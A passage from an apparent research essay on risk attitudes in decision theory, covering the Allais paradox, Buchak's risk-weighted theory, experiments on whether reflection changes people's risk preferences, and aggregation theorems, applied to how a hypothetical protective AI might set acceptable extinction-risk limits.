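| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option one picks. According to the sure-thing principle, one should ignore events in which both options turn out the same. That leaves tickets 1–11, which are identical in the two choices, so anyone who plays safe in the first should also play safe in the second. Most people don't, and no way of assigning utilities to the three sums makes their choices fit expected utility theory.

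Dora's choices do fit Buchak's theory. Suppose she assigns a value of 0 to winning nothing, 50 to a million and 100 to five million, and has the cautious risk function r(p) = p². In the first choice, the certain million is worth 50 to her and the gamble is worth 49.5. In the second, the chance of a million is worth 0.6 and the chance of five million is worth 1. An expected-utility maximiser with the same values would take the chance of five million both times.

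Some defenders of expected utility think that people like Dora are maximising it, and that Allais left regret out of the outcomes. Someone who gambles in the first choice and draws ticket 1 ends up with nothing and also regrets giving up a certain million. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* explains a cautious birdwatcher's choice in the same way, saying that she would feel bad if she picked the riskier nature reserve and saw no birds. This explanation is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to feel regret.

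A person might still think it worse for humanity to die out through an avoidable gamble than through bad luck, even if no one is left to mind. But it would have to be much worse. For Dora to get her 0.75% limit by maximising expected utility, while still valuing the restricted world at 98.5, she would have to rate an avoidable extinction at about −99 and an unavoidable one at 0. The Encyclopedia also mentions the general worry that expected utility theory no longer rules anything out if one can always add such details to the outcomes.

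Buchak's theory also has trouble accounting for the Allais choices. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue that the theory is about everything that matters in a person's life, not just the prize money. Her model turns out to be risk-seeking on one natural way of describing the gambles in those terms. This weakens the Allais choices as support for her theory, but it doesn't show that the people who make those choices are mistaken.

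### What it costs to break the sure-thing principle

The standard argument that they are mistaken is that others could exploit them. Suppose the lottery organiser offers Dora a version of the first choice. He will draw a ticket and tell her whether it is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets a million. If it is, she can take a million or a gamble with ten chances in eleven of winning five million.

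Before the draw, Dora wants to take the million either way, since that guarantees it. But she foresees that if he draws one of the first eleven tickets, she will change her mind, because the gamble will then be worth 83 to her and the million only 50. So she would pay a small fee now to give up the later choice. Whichever ticket he draws, she ends up with a million minus the fee, when she could have had the whole million by keeping the choice and refusing the gamble. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects to Buchak's theory because it can lead people into plans like this, which are worse than some available alternative however events turn out. Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend every axiom of expected utility theory.

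The same example shows that Dora would refuse free information. If she chose between the two lotteries without hearing about the ticket, she would take the certain million, so she would rather not hear. A protective AI with her attitude might similarly turn down a free safety test to avoid being tempted by the result. That seems worse than losing a small fee to the organiser of a strange lottery.

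The usual reply is that Dora should make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. She could decide before the draw to take the million, take it when the time comes, and pay nothing. Critics say resolute choice requires people to act against what they prefer at the moment of choosing, and Gustafsson has a chapter arguing against it.

If changing her mind after the draw is a failure of self-control, extrapolation would make Dora better at keeping to her plan and leave her risk attitude as it was. If she really does prefer the gamble once she hears about the ticket, more self-control won't help, and she would have to change her attitude or accept the loss. Briggs and Pettigrew have both argued that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Buchak has replied that their arguments fail, though she admits that they bring out some drawbacks of her theory. Pettigrew's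 later paper on extinction argues for a risk-sensitive theory, so at least one expert who thought about the question for years did not end up defending risk neutrality.

### Averaging over many gambles

Another argument for expected utility is that people face many gambles in a lifetime, and the good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, shows that a person with r(p) = p² who values each extra dollar equally would make the same choices. A single bet is worth −$25 to them, but a hundred are worth about $4,005, and even three are worth taking.

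Thoma points out that real life is a long series of such bets. People decide every day whether to take an unreliable train or try a new place for lunch. If they plan for their lives as a whole and keep to their plans, they should accept nearly every small gamble with a good average payoff, as an expected-utility maximiser would. It is then hard to see what the risk function adds. People could avoid this conclusion by considering each gamble separately, but then their choices would depend on how many gambles they happened to think about at once.

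This is a good argument about small gambles, and Thoma limits her conclusion to those. It would apply to much of a protective AI's work, such as deciding how strictly to inspect thousands of laboratories where an accident might injure a few people. Someone who disliked each of those risks on its own would probably accept many of them after considering them together.

Wilkinson shows that the argument doesn't work for rare decisions with very high stakes. His example is a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and having a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Someone with r(p) = p² prefers the certain cure if they choose once, but the gamble if they will face the choice at least 11 times. With r(p) = p⁴ it takes 55 repetitions, and with r(p) = p⁵ well over a thousand. However many small gambles a person has ahead of them, there are always stakes high enough for their risk attitude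 to make a difference. Some decisions are also never repeated. For example, Wilkinson cites Truman's decision about whether to use nuclear weapons.

Averaging suits extinction even less, because extinction ends the series. Samuelson's colleague could win back a lost $100 on a later bet, but nobody could make up for a technology that killed everyone. Suppose a protective AI will face n technologies, each with the same independent risk p of extinction, and each ban makes the world 1.5% less valuable. Permitting them all leaves a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of survival, so with r(p) = p² that policy is worth 100 × (1 − p)²ⁿ. Banning them all is worth 100 × 0.985ⁿ. The number of technologies cancels out, so Dora's limit for each one is always 0.75%, while an expected-utility maximiser's stays at 1.5%. Repetition, which persuaded Samuelson's colleague after three bets, would therefore never bring Dora any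 closer to neutrality about extinction.

Without the averaging argument, the case for correcting Dora rests mainly on the sure-thing principle and on the ways someone could exploit her. Those arguments show that her attitude has disadvantages, but they don't clearly show that it is an error, especially if an idealised person can keep to a plan. So it would be a mistake to build a protective AI on the assumption that extrapolation will make everyone risk-neutral.

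### If reason does require expected utility

Suppose the defenders of expected utility are right and the AI knows it. It still has to decide how to correct Dora, who values the restricted world at 98.5 and wants a limit of 0.75%. It could keep the 98.5 and raise her limit to 1.5%, or keep her limit and conclude that she really values the restricted world at about 99.25. Either correction would make her an expected-utility maximiser, and the axioms don't favour one over the other, because they only require her preferences to be consistent with one another.

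Some philosophers and economists would go further and deny that there is anything to correct, because they think a person's choices under risk define their utilities. On that view, if these three outcomes were all that Dora ever had to choose between, the restricted world would be worth 99.25 to her. The AI would need another kind of evidence to disagree, such as how many years in the restricted world she would exchange for a year in the flourishing one. Even then, someone would have to decide whether her answer about years or her answer about risk was the better guide to what she wants.

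Expected utility theory also leaves people free to value the outcomes very differently. Ana and Chloe differ only in how they value the outcomes, and this makes Chloe's limit a hundred times higher. In Buchak's examples of cautious and venturesome people, the risk attitude changes the limit only by a factor of about two in either direction. So settling the dispute about risk attitudes might remove less of the disagreement than one would expect from how much philosophers have written about it.

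Learning more might not make Ana and Chloe agree. Suppose they both know exactly what the restricted world would be like. The AI watches everyone, nobody may do certain kinds of research, and people live long and comfortable lives. Ana thinks this leaves nearly everything that makes life good, while Chloe thinks people who can't choose their own risks have lost a tenth of it. More detail would give them more to think about, but they could still disagree about how much losing that choice matters.

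## Whether reflection brings risk attitudes together

Economists and psychologists have run several experiments in which people choose between gambles, learn something about their choices, and then choose again, mostly to find out whether people who break the rules of expected utility theory think they have made a mistake. These experiments are the closest researchers can get to watching someone think for fifty extra years about how much risk of extinction to accept. The results give some idea of what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might do to a risk attitude.

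### How far apart people start

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured willingness to take risks in 80,000 people in 76 countries. It differed substantially between countries, but even more among people within the same country. Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk is therefore probably within countries, and extrapolating each country's volition separately wouldn't remove it.

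Older people in the survey took fewer risks. This is awkward for an AI that simulates fifty more years of a person's life, because it would have to decide whether the extra caution is wisdom or just a result of getting old. If the AI counts it as wisdom, people might agree on a stricter limit simply because the AI has aged them all. (Older people also grew up in different times, so age may not be the cause.)

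*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) cites a survey that asked older Americans about hypothetical gambles and estimated the curvature of each person's utility. The estimates varied widely, from 2.5 for a person at the tenth percentile to 16 for a person at the ninetieth. If a pension had equal chances of paying $50,000 or $100,000 a year, the first person would value it the same as a certain $65,000 a year, and the second the same as about $52,000.

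In Jones's model, a curvature of 2.5 means running the AI for about three years, at a total risk of 3%. A curvature of 16 means running it for four months, at a total risk of 0.3%. People's answers about pensions may be a poor guide to how they feel about extinction, but if they carry over, the AI would start with people whose limits differ by a factor of about nine.

### Arguments for and against the sure-thing principle

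In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a version of the Allais choices, which often lead people to break the sure-thing principle. Those who broke it then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, note that the study had only 29 participants and that the choices were hypothetical.

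Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Before reading the arguments, 87 of them obeyed the principle, and afterward 86 did.

The number of people breaking the principle hardly changed, from 60 to 61, but 65 people had switched. Of the 60 who broke it at first, 32 started obeying it, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it stopped. The violations also became less random. At first, people broke the principle in both possible directions. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 did so in the direction that Allais had defended, by taking the safe option only in the first choice. Most of those who had done the reverse, for which nobody has offered a good argument, stopped doing so.

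Allais's argument persuaded no larger a share of the people who initially disagreed with it than the opposing argument did. The experimenters concluded that his was more persuasive because 31 people moved from obeying the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 moved the other way, but more than twice as many people had started out obeying the principle.

Reflection therefore removed some choices that people had no good reason for, but did not settle the dispute between the two positions that have arguments behind them. In this experiment, Dora, who gives bad outcomes extra weight, would read only the case for the sure-thing principle, while Ben, who maximises expected utility, would read only the case against it. Each might adopt the other's position. In Yudkowsky's terms, this would give their extrapolated volitions a lot of spread, because the outcome would depend on what each of them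 happened to read.

### Choices that break a rule people have endorsed

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. For each of six rules, people could either have the rule applied to their choices or choose for themselves, knowing that the decision might count for real money. They picked the rule about 85% of the time. To check that people weren't agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that gives you C over A if you prefer A to B and B to C. People picked these opposites about 10% of the time.

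The subjects then chose between lotteries that the experimenters had selected to make them break the rules. People who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. The experimenters then showed each rule on a screen beside the choices that broke it. The subject could change a choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Across 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and left the conflict alone 37% of the time. The figures vary a great deal from rule to rule:

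| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time you face the same choice | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't change your choice because an option you rejected is gone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't change your choice when a prospect that both options share is swapped for another | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
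| Don't change your choice when both options are mixed with the same third lottery | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the option with the better chance of winning more than any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Dora's attitude conflicts only with the fourth and fifth rules, which are closely related to the sure-thing principle. People changed their choices in just under 40% of conflicts with those two rules. The overall figure is higher mainly because of the first three rules, which both cautious and risk-neutral people can accept.

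The other 60% did not necessarily think it over and side with Dora. The last rule in the table was the most popular of the six, and 90% of people endorsed it, yet they left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Some people may not have understood the screen. Others may have been tired, since people left 31% of their first conflicts with a rule unresolved and 40% of their last, although that difference could be chance.

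A changed choice isn't clear evidence of insight either. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested the fifth rule and its opposite on 500 people online. When people had picked the rule but made choices that conflicted with it, they changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. When the conflict was with the deliberately bad opposite, people who had picked it changed their choices just as often, 31% of the time, and dropped it 22% of the time.

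The online subjects also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the good rule, while people with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. This is only a correlation for a single rule, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if clearer thinking led people toward expected utility.

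### Retirement choices reconsidered

Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students, with an average age of about 21, hypothetical choices about retirement. In one version, a student could choose at age 35 between a safe investment, which would provide $100,000 a year to live on after 65, and a risky one with an even chance of doing well or badly. At 50, a student who had taken the risk could lock in $150,000 a year if the investment had done well or $72,000 if it had done badly, or could gamble again.

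The experimenters asked about the same investments in seven formats. For example, one format showed a gamble whose prize was another gamble, and another showed the final amounts with their overall probabilities. According to expected utility theory, the format shouldn't matter. When a student had chosen differently in two formats, the experimenters used a computer to show both choices together and ask whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. The student could then change either choice, both or neither. The experimenters invited 275 students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned and repeated the whole procedure.

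Among those who returned, contradictions between formats fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

One kind of contradiction didn't become less common in either session. Suppose a student's investments have done badly, and she has to choose between a certain $72,000 a year and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. Some students chose differently when the screen also showed, greyed out, the richer future they had missed. Under standard theory, that future is irrelevant and shouldn't affect the choice. If people respond the same way when the risk is catastrophe, the risk they accept from a new technology might depend on what they had missed out on because of earlier bans.

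Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in the students' average caution, although their estimate is noisy. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, 2022), a short summary of what appears to be the same project, gives a sample of 601 and reports that reconsidered choices were less risk averse. The two accounts conflict, so it isn't clear whether reconsidering made the students less cautious. Kimball (2020), in a blog post about the experiment titled *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball*, says that the format affected individuals' choices but made little systematic difference to overall caution.

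### Whether the wording steers the revision

When an experimenter shows people two conflicting choices and asks whether they make sense, people may take the question as a hint about the right answer. Benjamin and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of all experiments like theirs. To check for it, they also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the pairs that disagreed. This shows that students didn't change their answers just because someone asked, but they may still have been trying to look consistent, since a student who thought the experimenter wanted agreement would have had no reason to change a pair that already agreed.

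Herweg and colleagues reran a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in Bonn with more neutral wording. They called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules" and left out the absurd opposite rules, whose presence in the earlier experiment may have made the sensible ones look better. People saw only what the assistant would have picked, whereas in the earlier experiment they were told that their choices were inconsistent with the rule. People in the new experiment could revise any of their choices, including those that didn't conflict with anything.

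Average support for the rules was 61%, and only 40% endorsed the rule about swapping a shared outcome, compared with 82% in Ohio. In the main comparison, 237 people each faced four rules, giving 948 cases. In about a quarter of these, the person broke the rule and then responded in a way that could be clearly interpreted. In nearly 70% of those responses, the person rejected the rule and kept breaking it, which the experimenters count as intentional. In the rest, the person accepted the rule and corrected their choices.

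Part of this difference comes from whom the experimenters counted. Suppose Dora never endorses the rule about shared outcomes, breaks it, and later changes nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck's revision figures exclude her because they cover only people who endorsed the rule. The Bonn method counts her as breaking the rule on purpose. It probably counts too many people this way, because it would treat Dora the same as someone who likes making their own decisions and is too tired to revise them. And if someone corrected their choices but still turned down the assistant, the experimenters didn't count the original choices as a mistake.

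The Bonn lotteries also gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the better option had a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for the worse one, and both had a 20% chance of paying €30. But on a fifth of the draws, the better option paid nothing while the worse one paid €30, so anyone who chose the better option risked regretting it. In an earlier experiment with a similar choice, 42% of people took the worse option. Since regret of this kind can't explain caution about extinction, some of the intentional violations in Bonn may have no counterpart in a protective AI's decisions.

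Herweg and colleagues changed the lotteries and the counting as well as the wording, so their results don't show how much the wording mattered by itself. The older disagreement is easier to explain. In Osnabrück, between 38% and 48% of the people who started with Allais's pattern switched to obeying the sure-thing principle. In Ohio, people changed their choices in a similar share of the conflicts with the two related rules, just under 40%. The main difference is that Slovic and Tversky, and the economists in Osnabrück, also gave people who obeyed the principle a reason to stop, and many of them did.

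Choosing which arguments to present is therefore a large part of designing an extrapolation. If the AI explains to people why their choices break an axiom, but not why someone might want to break it, it will probably find that extrapolated humanity follows expected utility more closely than present-day humanity does. A fairer procedure would present both cases, but most of these experiments give little idea of what the result would be.

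### Becoming consistent and coming to agree

Ana, Ben and Chloe obey every axiom of expected utility theory and want risk limits of 0.1%, 1.5% and 10% respectively. The procedures in these experiments would give them no reason to change their limits, because each person's preferences are consistent.

Reconsidering could even push people further apart. Suppose ten students answer two versions of the same question, and all of them take the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Each student is inconsistent, but they all make the same choices. After thinking it over, five choose the safe option both times and five choose the gamble both times. Every student is now consistent and the average level of caution is unchanged, but half the group now disagrees with the other half.

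The retirement experiment fits this explanation about as well as it fits convergence. Benjamin and colleagues used a model that assumes everyone maximises expected utility, and estimated that random variation in the students' answers fell by 70%. A fall like this makes each student's answers more predictable without necessarily making cautious students more like bold ones.

An experiment on convergence would have to measure how far apart people are before and after they reflect, and include the reasons Ana and Chloe disagree. They could, for example, spend a month discussing what life in the restricted world would be like and how bad it would be. The experiments on revision mostly test whether people follow rules of choice, which is a smaller part of the disagreement.

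### Fear and discussion

Risk attitudes also change without reflection. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, found that an Italian bank's clients became substantially more risk averse after the 2008 financial crisis. To see whether fear could be responsible, they showed some people a horror film in a laboratory. Those people would accept 27% less money in place of a gamble than people who hadn't seen the film.

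People can seem to agree about risk because the same event has frightened them. If the AI began its extrapolation a week after a laboratory accident killed thousands of people, it might find that both Ana and Chloe favoured a strict limit. Their agreement might last only as long as their fear. CEV is supposed to leave out motives that people disown, so the AI could try to discount the fear. But some people would say the accident had taught them something, whereas a horror film teaches nobody anything about gambles. The AI would have to distinguish what the accident taught people from the fear it caused.

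Under CEV, people also grow up together, so discussion matters as much as private reflection. In the 1960s, psychologists found that groups often made riskier choices after a discussion than their members had made alone. Later studies also found shifts toward caution. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction most members already favoured. It can therefore bring the members of each group closer together while moving a cautious group and a bold group further apart. An AI that simulates people growing up among like-minded neighbours might find several stable opinions about risk, while one that mixes everyone together might find a single opinion, perhaps because the majority had pressured everyone else into agreeing.

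The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has had experts and skilled forecasters argue for months about how likely humanity is to go extinct. They often remained far apart. This is little evidence about their risk attitudes, because they were arguing about probabilities. A forecaster who thinks a technology carries a 0.1% risk and one who thinks it carries a 5% risk may both want to limit the risk to 1.5%. If so, a protective AI that knew the true probability could end their disagreement by telling them.

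### From lottery prizes to extinction

The largest prize was $30 in Ohio and €60 in Bonn. Benjamin and colleagues point out that choices over such small sums mostly measure loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. For this reason they asked about retirement instead, but those choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the participants. Experimenters can use real stakes only when the gambles are small, so any experiment about extinction has to rely on hypothetical choices.

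Another problem is that the retirement choices used only chances of 25%, 50% and certainty, because these are easy to understand. A protective AI has to know how people compare a 99% chance of a good future with a 99.9% chance. The retirement experiment wouldn't distinguish Ben from someone who follows expected utility theory at even odds but insists on certainty when everyone's survival is at stake.

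Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and the longest consisted of two sessions a few weeks apart. Longer reflection might bring people's risk attitudes closer together than these experiments could. The people who have thought longest about risk attitudes are probably philosophers such as Buchak and Briggs, who know each other's arguments well and still disagree about whether giving bad outcomes extra weight is rational. They may not be a representative sample, though, since disagreement is a large part of philosophers' work.

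## Combining the risk attitudes of people who still differ

Suppose the AI has finished extrapolating, and some people are still much more cautious than others, even though they all know the facts and nobody can fault their reasoning. The AI has to permit or forbid each hazardous technology for everybody, so it needs a rule for combining their attitudes to risk.

Two conditions on such a rule look hard to reject. The first, which economists call ex ante Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one risky prospect to another, the AI should prefer it too. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out. The second, statewise dominance, is that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better however events turn out. When people differ about risk, the two conditions can lead to opposite choices.

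### Harsanyi's theorem

When the economist John Harsanyi began working on social choice under risk in the 1950s, welfare economists assumed that people were certain about the alternatives they ranked (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*). Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumes that each person's preferences and society's preferences fit expected utility theory, and that society prefers whatever everyone prefers. It follows that society must value each outcome by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

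A small case shows why it has to be a sum. Two people can each end up with a utility of 1 or 0. In one lottery, a coin toss decides which of them gets the 1. In another, the toss decides whether both get it or neither does. Each person has an expected utility of ½ in both lotteries, so neither of them minds which one society picks, and society should be indifferent too. If V is the value society puts on an outcome, then

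V(1, 0) + V(0, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(0, 0).

Rearranging gives V(1, 1) − V(0, 1) = V(1, 0) − V(0, 0), so a gain to the first person adds the same value whether the second person has 1 or 0. If this is true of every gain, the value of an outcome is the sum of what each person's utility adds, with no extra penalty when one person has everything and the other has nothing.

Under the theorem, a protective AI would base its risk limit on a weighted sum of people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Ana, Ben and Chloe, who want limits of 0.1%, 1.5% and 10%, value the restricted world at 96.13 on average, so the limit is 3.87% if the AI gives them equal weight. If Ana counts ten times as much as each of the others, the limit falls to 1.04%. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses a related worry, which the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection: unless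 the utility numbers have some connection to well-being, it isn't clear why anyone should care about their sum.

Later versions of the theorem assume less. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive the claim that society maximises expected utility from statewise dominance and some other axioms, rather than assuming it. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove theorems that don't need expected utility theory. However, Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, points out that their approach assumes everyone ranks risky prospects in the same way, which isn't true of people with different risk attitudes.

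### Ann and Ben

Ann is risk-averse and Ben, unlike the risk-neutral Ben of the earlier examples, is risk-seeking. Ann's risk function, the weight she puts on a benefit with probability p, is p², and Ben's is the square root of p. The AI must choose between two policies for them, and the results depend on which of two equally likely states is actual. The numbers are amounts of welfare.

| | State 1 (50%) | State 2 (50%) | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
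|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | Ann 4, Ben 10 | Ann 4, Ben 0 | 4 | 7.07 |
| Prospect B | Ann 11, Ben 6 | Ann 1, Ben 6 | 3.5 | 6 |

Under B, Ann is sure of 1 and has a 50% chance of 10 more. She gives that chance a weight of only 0.25, so B is worth 3.5 to her and she prefers the certain 4 she gets under A. Ben gives a 50% chance a weight of about 0.71, so he would rather gamble on 10 than take a certain 6, and he prefers A too.

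But A is sure to turn out worse. In state 1, the worse-off person has 4 under A and 6 under B, and the better-off person has 10 under A and 11 under B. In state 2, the worse-off person has 0 under A and 1 under B, and the better-off person has 4 under A and 6 under B. The total is also 3 higher under B in both states. An AI that favours neither person must regard B's outcome as better in each state, so statewise dominance requires it to choose B, while ex ante Pareto requires it to choose A.

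If Ann and Ben were both neutral about risks to their welfare, Ann would value B at 6 and Ben would value A at only 5. Both would then prefer B.

One argument for B is that the AI already knows it would choose B if it learned which state was real, whether that was state 1 or state 2. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend overriding people's unanimous preferences in some cases in their chapter *Decide As You Would with Full Information!*. On the other side, neither Ann nor Ben asked for the more equal result. Ann could complain that the AI made her gamble when she didn't want to, and Ben that it wouldn't let him gamble when he did.

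In practice the AI might find a third option. If welfare can be moved between Ann and Ben, the AI could choose B and then make transfers so that Ann always has 5 and Ben has 12 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Both would prefer this to A, and it is better than A in both states.

Ann and Ben might also care about each other. Anyone who cared equally about both of them would prefer B whatever their risk attitude, because the total is higher in each state. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) counts what people want for others as well as for themselves, so extrapolated people may face this conflict less often than the example suggests. Cibinel avoids the complication by treating only self-interested preferences as relevant to social choice.

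### When people agree because their beliefs are opposed

People can also agree on a policy because some of them are wrong. Suppose a plan to alter the climate will shift the rains either north or south. The region that gets the rain gains 10, and the other loses 15. Northerners are 80% sure the rains will shift north, and southerners are 80% sure they will shift south. Each side expects a gain of 5, so both want the plan, even though it will do more harm than good wherever the rain goes.

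The economist Philippe Mongin called this sort of agreement spurious unanimity, meaning roughly that people share a preference but for different reasons. According to Cibinel, Mongin suggested giving up ex ante Pareto in all such cases.

The agreement about the rain disappears when everyone has the same information. If the AI tells everyone that each direction has a 50% chance, northerners and southerners both expect to lose 2.5 and reject the plan. CEV would share this information automatically, because everyone in the extrapolation knows what the AI knows. The agreement might persist if the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, because well-informed northerners and southerners could still pick different figures within the range.

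Shared information doesn't help with Ann and Ben, who already agree that each state has a 50% chance. Neither has made a mistake that the AI could correct, though their agreement could be called spurious too, since Ann likes A because it is safe for her and Ben likes it because it lets him gamble. Cibinel uses a restricted form of ex ante Pareto, which applies only when everyone has the same evidence, knows what is good for them, and has consistent and reasonable preferences. He thinks the principle is very hard to resist under those conditions. Extrapolation is supposed to bring about similar conditions.

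### How little disagreement it takes

Simon Blessenohl argued in 2020 that the conflict is general. As Cibinel puts it in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), anyone who chooses for people with different risk attitudes must sometimes pick either an act that everyone likes less than another or one that is sure to turn out worse than another. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, notes that Blessenohl's argument requires considerably less of society's preferences than Buchak's theory does. The AI therefore can't escape the conflict just by adopting a risk function between Ann's and Ben's.

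In *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, Nissan-Rozen presents the problem as a trilemma by showing that three principles can't all be true. The first, which he calls the Common Principle, says that a policy is better if in every state it produces more total benefit and spreads it more equally. The second is ex ante Pareto. The third, pluralism about risk attitudes, says that a person may weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities.

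In his example, one person is risk-neutral and the other has Ann's attitude. The AI can choose between two policies. The first gives the risk-neutral person an even chance of 0 or 7 and the other a certain 2.7. The second gives both of them 1.9 in one state and 4.9 in the other. Both people prefer the first policy, though by less than 0.2 each. The second policy gives them equal amounts in each state and has a higher total in both, by 1.1 in the first state and 0.1 in the second.

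Nissan-Rozen proves that a conflict like this can arise whenever one person is risk-neutral and another gives two equally likely states even slightly unequal weights. So extrapolation could bring people's risk attitudes very close together without removing the problem, though it would make the problem smaller. If everyone is nearly risk-neutral, the policy they all prefer can still be worse than the alternative in every state, but only by a small amount relative to what is at stake.

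The trilemma disappears if the AI rejects pluralism and treats everyone as neutral about risks to their own good. Ann's attitude would then be a mistake, but the arguments that it is one are inconclusive. Nissan-Rozen thinks pluralism is even more plausible when benefits are measured by something other than utility, such as years of life. Without pluralism, a person would have to regard fifty more years for certain as no better than an even chance of a hundred years or none.

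Requiring everyone to obey expected utility theory isn't enough. Cibinel points out that someone can maximise expected utility and still dislike risks to their welfare, because each extra unit of welfare can add less to their utility than the last. Ann and Ben could both be like this and still prefer A.

People could also share a risk attitude and still have a problem. Nissan-Rozen says his trilemma doesn't arise in Buchak's framework if everyone has the same cautious risk function. But he thinks requiring this would be hard to justify, since being risk-neutral seems at least permissible. Nebel describes a different conflict that arises even when everyone is exactly as cautious as Ann.

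| | State 1 (50%) | State 2 (50%) | Value to Cat | Value to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect C | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 | 38 | 26 |
| Prospect D | Cat 32, Dan 28 | Cat 60, Dan 32 | 39 | 29 |

Cat and Dan both prefer D. Suppose the AI gives the worse-off person in each outcome three times as much weight as the better-off one. C's outcomes are then worth 32 in both states, while D's are worth 29 in state 1 and 39 in state 2. If the AI is also as cautious about these totals as Cat and Dan are about their own lives, it values D at 31.5 and chooses C, which neither of them wants. According to Nebel, the AI would be avoiding a risk that society faces but no individual does. A protective AI that simply copied the caution of the people it served could therefore forbid things that all of them had good reason to want.

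### What the AI could give up

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that the problem arises even when comparing how well off two people are, before anyone adds up their interests. They would like the comparison to satisfy statewise dominance, respect each person's own preferences between risky prospects, and not depend on risk attitudes when there is no risk.

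To see why these can't all hold, suppose two people both want as much money as possible. One is indifferent between $50 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The other is more cautious and prefers the certain $50. They would be equally well off if both won the gamble, and also if both lost, so by statewise dominance the gamble is as good for one as for the other. The certain $50 is also equally good for both. Since the gamble and the $50 are equally good for the first person, they must be equally good for the cautious person too, but she prefers the $50.

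Extrapolation doesn't avoid this result. Fleurbaey and Zuber want to respect the best evaluation of a person's interests, after removing flaws such as a bias toward the status quo. They were thinking partly of future generations, whose preferences nobody knows yet and whom a protective AI would also have to consider.

If the AI gives up statewise dominance, it can value each gamble at the certain amount that the person would accept in its place. Suppose the cautious person has an even chance of $1 or $100 and would accept about $30 instead, while the risk-neutral person has an even chance of nothing or $99 and would accept $49.50. The AI would judge that she is worse off than he is, although she will have a dollar more than him whether they both win or both lose. Fleurbaey and Zuber add that if the AI recalculated these amounts as events unfolded, it would probably contradict its earlier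 judgments.

Alternatively, the AI could let people's risk attitudes affect how good it judges an outcome to be, even after the risk is resolved. Cibinel argues for this using a choice between two medicines for two patients. One medicine will completely cure one patient and leave the other ill, with equal chances for each. The other is certain to cure both halfway. Two venturesome patients would prefer the first medicine, and two cautious patients would prefer the second. Respecting their preferences means that one complete cure is better than two partial ones if the patients are venturesome, and worse if they are cautious. Each patient's welfare in each outcome is the same either way, so something besides welfare must affect how good the outcomes are.

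In an earlier paper, Cibinel tries to escape Blessenohl's dilemma by taking into account the complaints people could make about a choice. On such a view, B's outcomes might be worse than they look because Ann could complain that the AI made her gamble. But Cibinel later proves that every theory of this type either fails to respect the value of welfare in at least one important way or, in choices without risk, gives some people's welfare priority over others' because of their attitudes to risk. In the second case, an AI handing out a scarce vaccine might favour one patient over another because of how they feel about gambling, even when the outcomes are certain.

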